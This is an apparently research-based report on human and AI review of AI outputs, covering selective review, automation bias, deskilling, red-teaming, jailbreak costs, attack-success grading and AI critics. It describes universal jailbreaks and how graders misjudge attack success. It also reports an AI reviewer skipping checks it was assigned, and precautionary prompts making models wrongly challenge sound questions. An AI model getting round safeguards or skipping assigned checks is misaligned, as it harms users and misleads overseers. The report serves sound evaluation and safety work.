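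Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested selective review on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and were offered a bonus for accuracy. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be accurate on average, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

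In a first round, the researchers measured how accurate 1,501 people were at each level of AI confidence. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident in either direction, people did worse than if they had copied its answer. The researchers therefore designed a rule in which the AI would decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people would decide the rest. They then tested the rule on new participants.

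| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without its probability otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

Having people decide every case with the AI's help was slightly worse than using the AI alone, while selective review was better than both. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added almost nothing, since that probability carries little information when the AI is uncertain. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI, rather than from having them work together on the same case.

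People went wrong mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Correcting for this in a statistical model raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting people's distrust of the AI. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that reviewers can fail by overruling the AI too often as well as by deferring to it. It is also weak evidence against Berger and colleagues' optimism about feedback. Participants saw the right answer after every statement and still overruled the AI too often, although they never received the explanations that Berger and colleagues think feedback needs.

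Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Alone, the model judged 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Selective review would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points.

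When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The participants were members of the public who spent about 45 seconds on each statement, and professional fact-checkers would presumably add more. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with the formula, in which a given reviewer helps in fewer cases as e falls.

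Selective review depends on the AI assigning low confidence to drafts that might be wrong. If it assigns high confidence to a draft with an error, such as the wrong waiting time for a stool sample, the draft reaches the patient without review. A hospital that uses selective review should therefore check a random sample of the high-confidence drafts. It should also send some kinds of message to a clinician whatever the score, because a few errors in them could outweigh the whole benefit of reviewing selectively.

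### Warning reviewers about particular cases

Where the law or common sense requires a person to see every output, an organisation can try to raise the catch rate instead. A general warning to be careful may raise c and w together, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. A warning on the outputs most likely to be wrong should work better.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning in a follow-up to their trial with 44 physicians. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, with each recommendation, an accuracy rating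 with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those of three AI models from different families.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, wrong advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, though the two trials differed in their physicians and design.

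This is one of the better results for any attempt to reduce automation bias, and the remedy costs little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no difference on average, so it may matter that the rating in this trial came from models other than the one giving the advice. However, Qazi and colleagues gave both parts of the warning together, so either could have produced the gain. Half of the trial's recommendations were also wrong, whereas a hospital's tool might be wrong once in 50 drafts, and physicians who see 49 green lights in a row may stop looking at them. A green light on a wrong draft could even make them less likely to catch the error.

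### More output for the same reviewers

A catch rate measured at one workload may not hold at a heavier one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

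The company mostly coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

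Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The lost human review may have been adding little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people no longer caught. It's also possible that the damage has not shown up. Developers reverse a change when it causes an obvious problem soon afterwards, and He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain.

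The researchers also found some cause for concern: by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, but developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The evidence against a sudden collapse in quality is stronger than the evidence against a slow decline.

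Reviewers in a hospital have limited attention. If a drafting tool leads patients to send more messages, or managers to expect more replies per hour, clinicians may keep correcting about the same number of drafts each day while approving many more. This would unintentionally lower the share of errors they catch.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Reviewers who do better on their own improve the AI's results, but relying on AI might gradually make them worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, some of which could become cancerous. AI software now marks possible polyps on the screen.

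In a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described by Sánchez, doctors found adenomas (a type of polyp that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterward. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or patient mix could account for part of the drop.

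Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
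|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group did significantly worse than before, and about as many doctors improved as declined.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its reviewers would remain in the same position as the Polish doctors.

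The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring about experienced doctors than its main result suggests. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which ran from late 2021 to mid-2025, and that learning could have hidden some loss.

Both studies measured how well doctors find polyps unaided, a skill related to catching an AI's mistakes but not the same. A hospital could guard against the risk by having its reviewers write some replies without AI every month, which would keep them in practice. Independent experts could compare these replies with the drafts the AI would have sent, so the hospital would know whether its reviewers were still better than the tool.

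## What does adversarial testing find, and do the fixes hold?

Adversarial testers find weaknesses in nearly every system they examine. The fixes usually make failures rarer or harder to produce, but they seldom remove the weakness, and some cause new errors on ordinary questions. None of the tests below measured whether users come to less harm.

### A test campaign from start to finish

Testers begin a campaign by choosing a specific harm to look for. "Unsafe advice" is too vague for two graders to count in the same way, so testers of the patient-portal tool might look for drafts that treat a false detail in the patient's message as true. They then decide how much time, money and knowledge of the system the imagined user has, and how many attempts the user can make. A confused patient sends one message and knows nothing about the model, while someone who wants a public chatbot to help with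 a weapon may have expert knowledge and weeks to keep trying.

Next the testers produce the attempts by writing them, editing real messages or having another AI generate variations. A grader counts the failures, and the developers try to fix the cause. They might change the instructions that the model receives with every message, retrain the model, add a filter or stop the tool from answering some kinds of question.

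After a fix, the testers run the test again. Suppose 200 messages mention a drug that doesn't exist, and in 80 drafts the tool discusses the drug as if it were real. The developers add an instruction to query unfamiliar drugs, and the count falls to 10. That result doesn't show whether the tool now handles false details better in general or only queries unfamiliar drugs. Testers can find out by repeating the exercise with an invented blood test. They also need to run ordinary messages to check whether the tool has started querying real drugs.

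Many testers use a fixed list of prompts, which is cheap and lets them put the same questions to every system. But developers can fix only the failures on the list and leave similar ones in place. Adaptive testers study how a defence reacts and adjust their next attempt. Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have often failed against them. A fixed list is therefore a poor test for deliberate misuse, because attackers can adapt too. It may still work well for a hospital that worries mainly about confused patients, if the messages are realistic, because those patients are not trying to get round anything.

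### Invented medical details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, ran a fixed test of hallucination on six language models. They created 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

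On average, the six models hallucinated in 66% of cases. Adding a warning that the information might be inaccurate cut the rate by a third, to 44%. The best model, GPT-4o, improved from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers made no significant difference. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a senior researcher who said the warning cut errors "nearly in half", which is more than the average reduction across the six models.

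Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later repeated the exercise on GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning, worse than GPT-4o, and in fewer than 8% with one.

Warnings also help with a different failure, obeying unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 cases. Brief reminders to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models.

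| Models and task | Failures without a warning | Failures with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, invented medical detail | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, invented medical detail | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, invented medical detail | 65% | 7.67% |
| Twenty open-weight models, unsafe instruction | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The same kind of fix removed a third of the failures in one test and almost nine tenths in another. A hospital that changes its model therefore can't assume that an old fix will work as well as before, or that it will be less necessary with a newer model.

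*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests like these, classes the one by Omar and colleagues as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is a good reason not to treat 66% as an error rate for a hospital, where few messages mention a disease that doesn't exist. The objection applies less to the finding that models elaborate on false details, since patients also give false details by accident when they misremember the names of drugs and tests.

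In a later test with more realistic material, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries and gave them to nine models. In one summary, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The announcement gives no failure rates, but it proposes that hospitals use the material to check whether the rate falls with each generation of models.

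### How newer models handle false premises

Models available in 2026 still often accept false premises, though some do so much less than others. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontics questions to five models in May and June 2026. Forty-five contained something made up, such as a bracket system that nobody sells. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. The most common problem by far was a citation the researchers could not verify.

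The dangerous kind of error appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a made-up element and in 1.8% of answers to other questions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which applied the category for fabricated treatment protocols only to questions with a made-up element. The models had no web search or other tools, and the newest was Claude Opus 4.5, so a current model that can look things up might do considerably better.

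*BullshitBench v2*, by the GitHub user petergpt, is a broader test of 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly challenged 34 of them and partly challenged another 39. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports that in a comparison of more than 80 models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other provider's. The three AI graders that score the answers agree only about 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. But this gap is large, which suggests that a developer's training choices can greatly reduce the weakness and that users need not rely on warnings alone.

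Warnings can also make a model report errors that aren't there. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, 2026) tested models on cancer patients' questions that rest on a false assumption. Automatically tuned precautionary instructions raised accuracy on these questions to 80%. But the models then reported a false assumption in 41% of the questions that physicians had confirmed were sound, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

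If 20 of every 1,000 portal messages rested on a false assumption, then at Zhu's rates the tool would handle 16 of them correctly and wrongly challenge about 400 of the other 980. A developer who retests only the prompts that failed will miss these wrongful challenges. A hospital needs to know how common they are, for the same reason that it needs to know how often reviewers override correct answers as well as how often they catch errors.

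### Changing only the identity

When a model invents a diagnosis, it may base it on the patient's demographics. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment by Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, who asked popular models about medical images without including them. In 18% of cases, the models gave a diagnosis based on the user's age, gender and race instead of asking for the image. For questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for roughly 77% of young Black patients.

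Testers usually check for bias with a matched-pair test, in which they compare a model's answers to two versions of a case that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name or a pronoun. If the answers differ on average across many pairs, the cause is either the cue or chance. Models often give different answers to the same question, so careful testers also submit identical versions to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

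Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, applied the idea to hiring. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the qualifications and career the same in all twelve. They then asked five models to estimate a salary for every version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert in human resources.

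Male versions received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $590 to $1,690 a year on a $60,000 salary. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

In the main comparison, the male and female versions also used different descriptions, so it was not a strict matched-pair test. A man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison on 300 résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the man a higher estimate in the role of ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of senior expert. Where these changes had a detectable effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

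The rest of the gap came from the descriptions. An employer may still care about that part, since people who write real references also tend to describe men and women differently. But hiding applicants' names would not remove it. The models in the study are fairly old and include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The more lasting lesson comes from the difference between the two roles, which shows that an employer should run the test with the same instructions it will use in practice.

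Fixes for bias have a mixed record. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the test included realistic context. The resulting bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, so testers who looked only for bias against those groups would have missed it.

A newer model is not necessarily a fix either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical facts but different identity labels. The models recommended a mental-health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. When Omar and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar test with 500 cases, they found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a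 mental-health assessment in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o.

### Attackers who keep trying

A person who wants to misuse a model can try again after every refusal, so tests for misuse often measure how much effort a successful attack takes. Testers look in particular for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

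An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one system. Another system, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute estimates this as roughly a 40-fold difference and links the progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

This is good evidence that fixes can make a system much harder to attack, even for experts who adapt to the defence. But it comes from one test of each of two systems, in biological misuse, which is among the best-defended areas. Some other recent systems still fell to basic, widely available methods, and the institute's testers often found the same model's safeguards much easier to bypass for other kinds of harmful request. The developer's effort on defences mattered most, and more capable models were not noticeably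 harder to attack. Open-weight models remain a special problem because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. It then calculated how much an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

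Finding a universal attack, meaning one that worked in every area tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is about 240 times the $58 one. FAR.AI writes that defences already exist for every weakness it found. If so, the weaker models are vulnerable mainly because their developers have not installed protections that competitors already use. That fits the AI Security Institute's view that the developer's effort matters most.

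All of these prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI reports that experts could find about ten times as many universal attacks on some models. Its own toolkit recombined known methods, whereas the institute's experts could invent new ones. This may help explain why FAR.AI found nothing in two models while the institute's testers had succeeded against every system they tried, although the two organisations tested different models. Neither organisation measured actual harm. The institute notes that a model's compliance may not be a good guide to risk, because the information it gives could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

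### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of systems' attack success rates are unsound. They draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The comparison would be meaningless if the first figure were for survival after two years and the second after three.

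They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires the same definition of success, the same range of harmful requests and the same limits on the attacker. Each rate must also estimate its quantity accurately, which depends on the grader.

Published rates often fail the first condition because researchers allow different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64%. Two teams testing the same system could therefore correctly report 2% and 64% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 50.

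The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If one request in 50 always succeeds and the other 49 never do, one attempt at each still gives a success rate of 2%, but repeated attempts don't raise it. A one-attempt test can't distinguish this system from one where every request has a 2% chance of success, even though a persistent attacker would eventually succeed on far more requests in the second system. Chouldechova and colleagues found that when they made a model's answers more random, the average one-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat, but the chance of success varied much more across requests.

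Real models seem to lie between the two extremes. In the experiment Nordqvist describes, the researchers ran each case ten times under the same conditions. In about 80% of these groups of ten, the model gave the same category of answer every time. In the rest, the category varied, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful. Testers who try each prompt only once will miss some of those failures.

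Two teams that use the same attempts can still get different results if they grade the replies differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and replies with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. A grader that searches only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, but a person may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

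Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the grading software. The researchers then applied eight graders from these papers to the same outputs from two old Llama models. One researcher labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand.

| Grader | Llama-2: successful attacks | Llama-3: successful attacks |
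|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A team could conclude that Llama-3 was the safer of the two models if it used the HarmBench classifier, or the less safe if it used OpenAI Moderation, although the human labels show little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged Llama-3 responses that mostly refused to help with bombs or other weapons, apparently because it processes the response without the request and is triggered by the mention of a bomb.

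An overall failure rate can look accurate even when most of the flags behind it are wrong. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of the 1,040 outputs (5.6%), and the human researcher flagged 48 (4.6%), but only 13 outputs were in both groups. A developer fixing the 58 outputs would work mostly on refusals and leave 35 of the 48 real failures unfixed.

The measured success rate also depends on the cut-off. One grader rated harm from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. A company that raised its cut-off from 3 to 5 between two tests could report that its fix had removed almost three quarters of the failures, even if the model had not changed.

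Attack success rates still have some use despite these results. All eight graders agreed that one of the two attack methods worked far better than the other, by 58 percentage points or more. The reversal between the two models occurred in a single comparison, six of the eight graders put the models within one percentage point of each other, and the difference the HarmBench classifier found was not statistically significant after correction. Graders are therefore likely to agree about very large differences, but a gap of a few points may come from the grader alone. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, check the grader against a small set of human labels, and report the cut-off. Their own human labels came from one person, so they treat those labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

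### From fewer failures to less harm

Evidence published since Feffer and colleagues raised concerns about "security theater" rebuts part of their criticism. Warnings have reduced hallucinations and unsafe choices in before-and-after tests, and some developers have made their systems far harder to attack. One measure increased the time an expert needs for an attack from ten minutes to seven hours.

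The charge still applies to a company that reports only that testing took place. The gains described here are visible because academic researchers, a government institute and a nonprofit published figures for comparable tests. A company could do the same by publishing its failure rates before and after a fix, measured with the same grader and cut-off. It would also need to have outside testers attack the repaired system with full knowledge of the repair, and to report how many ordinary requests the system handles worse than before.

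Even then, the figures would measure only behaviour in tests. To find out whether a fix protects patients, a hospital could randomly assign each incoming message to either the old or the repaired version of its tool, which would draft a reply. Clinicians would review the drafts as usual. Independent experts who did not know which version wrote each draft would then judge the replies that patients received. Judging the final replies matters because the fix may remove only errors that clinicians would have corrected anyway.

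Suppose one message in 50 contains a false detail, and the fix lowers the failure rate on those messages from 66% to 44%. If clinicians caught none of the failures, the hospital would need nearly 80 such messages per version, or roughly 8,000 messages of all kinds across the two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if clinicians already caught some of the failures. The experts should also judge a random sample of the ordinary messages, where Zhu's results suggest a fix may do damage.

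No one can run such an experiment on deliberate misuse, since it would mean knowingly giving some attackers a system with weaker safeguards. Developers could record how many harmful requests get through in real use before and after a fix, and compare the change with the rise testers measure in the cost of breaking the model. But FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try several others. A drop in one company's count might mean only that attackers had moved to a model that costs $58 to break, so investigators would have to count incidents across all the major models.

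## Can a second AI review the first?

A second AI can find many of the wrong statements in a text, including some that human reviewers missed. It is much worse at noticing what the text leaves out, and it is still unreliable at judging which problems matter.

### Critics, checkers, debates and votes

A critic is a model that reads an output and lists its faults. It needs enough knowledge to recognise errors unaided and some way to remove false alarms, because a model asked for faults will usually list some, whether or not they are real. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a critic that checks published AI research. One pass lists objective errors in formulas, calculations, tables and text, and a second pass rechecks each one and discards any that look like false alarms.

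A checker compares the output with a source, so it needs the right source. A critic given only the norovirus draft would have had little basis for flagging the three weeks, but a checker could have flagged them if it also had the record showing that the sample was for a calprotectin test.

In a debate, one model argues that the output is right, another argues that it is wrong, and a person or a third model decides. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out. This requires at least one debater who knows about the flaw and a judge who can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Judging is easier if the debaters must quote the record. If neither model knows that a calprotectin sample needs a longer wait, for example, neither will raise the point.

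In a vote, several models review the output separately. Suppose three models each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound statements, and their mistakes are independent. A hospital that acts only when at least two models flag a statement will catch 65% of errors and wrongly flag about 3% of sound statements. If it acts when any model flags a statement, it will catch 94% of errors but wrongly flag 27% of sound statements. Both results depend on the mistakes being independent, since three models that always make the same mistakes are no better than one.

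### Finding wrong statements

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The models easily found the first set of errors, so Litvak made a harder set, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer would expect to see. The table shows some of the results.

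| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the systems found 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the researchers' advance registration and their statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion. No system flagged the omission, though without this information a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the most flattering one.

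Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments described real faults in the original papers. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, so high scores may come partly from commenting more. An AI matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its work.

The general level is probably about right, though. Litvak cites a University of Chicago team that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The team's best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. Neither figure shows how AI compares with people, because Litvak didn't give the same papers to human reviewers.

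Bianchi's team did measure false alarms. They checked 316 possible errors that their critic had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. The papers had all passed peer review, so the critic added something to human review. However, most of the errors it identified were minor, and when the team planted 90 errors in their own papers, it found only 60% of them.

In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) used two models in sequence on 28 German-language guidelines for treating cancer and blood diseases. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, a GPT model filtered the list, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typos and inconsistencies. They also found a few errors that could affect care, including an invalid scoring formula and an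 incorrect definition of a disease stage. A second model that only filters can remove the first one's false alarms, but it won't find errors the first one missed.

An AI reviewer seems good enough to take over much of the search for errors in checkable facts. A person still has to sort the real errors from the false alarms, which is less work than finding them. At GPT-5.5's rate, though, that person would have to read about 50 comments per paper.

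### Whether the reviewer looks

An AI reviewer also has to make the effort to check. In October 2026 Lijo tested how much checking Claude Sonnet 5.5 would do on one-page financial briefs that another AI had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could check them all with nine lookups, each showing one line of a company's accounts. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

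When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line.

Lijo then told the model that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but didn't check anything.

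The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error. This was a small test of one model whose instructions spelled out the costs, and the model largely decided when to check by weighing them. Other instructions might produce more checking or less. The failure to check resembles that of a clinician who relaxes after months of good drafts, but it is easier to remedy. An organisation can require a lookup for every figure and use software to count the lookups, but it has no such way to verify a clinician's attention.

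Lijo also found a case where review was a waste. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review its drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and no errors got through either way.

### Finding what is missing

A reviewer can look up a figure that appears in a draft but has nothing to look up when a fact is missing. Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters for AI judges that check clinical notes written by AI scribes. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs they removed a fact from one note, and in 202 they added or altered something. The judge received the consultation transcript and assessed each note. A judge that guessed would rate the faulty note lower half the time.

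The researchers tried eight designs of judge. The judges ranked the two notes correctly 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. The task is harder in practice, because a hospital has only one note and no error-free version to compare it with. When assessing single notes, the design that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

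Fox and colleagues then measured five kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Effect on omissions |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | About 5 more pairs in 100 in the right order, but more false alarms |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | About 5 more pairs in 100, with fewer flags on faulty and complete notes alike |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | About 4 more pairs in 100 |
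| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | Flagged 26% of notes with an omission, up from 13%, but also 12% of complete notes |
| Have software rewrite the instructions repeatedly | No gain on new notes |

None of these produced a judge that a hospital could use. The researchers got better results when they had a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. This replaced the broad question of whether anything was missing with nearly 40 specific ones. A rule that flagged any note lacking a critical fact caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt, with more room for reasoning, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

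If 100 of 1,000 notes contained an omission, the first method would find about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms. The second would find 37 and raise 56 false alarms. Even these rates may not hold outside the test. The single-prompt version flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, but 44% of the real commercial scribe notes with no verified error also scored below 10, so a hospital would have to set its own cut-off.

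The original eight designs did poorly partly because the judges ran without extended reasoning. Allowing it raised the share of omission pairs that one design ordered correctly from 57% to 67%. The simplest list-based method ordered 79% of the same pairs correctly without extended reasoning, but it resembles the way the researchers built the test, which may have favoured it. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method had produced which verdict agreed with the list-based method every time, but that physician had co-written the paper.

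Physicians in the portal experiment missed most errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people don't seem to share this weakness. An AI can check for some omissions if somebody first decides what the text must contain. A hospital could require every reply about a stool sample to state which test it is for and how long to wait, and an AI could then look for both. Nobody can write such a list for every message, and omissions that people didn't anticipate will remain hard for a second AI to find.

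### Judging what matters

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

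| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's 60% was higher than the best human reviewers' score, but the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI, but it seems more likely to have helped, because a reviewer who reports only the five strongest points will have a better average. The result does show that the AI's main points were worth reading.

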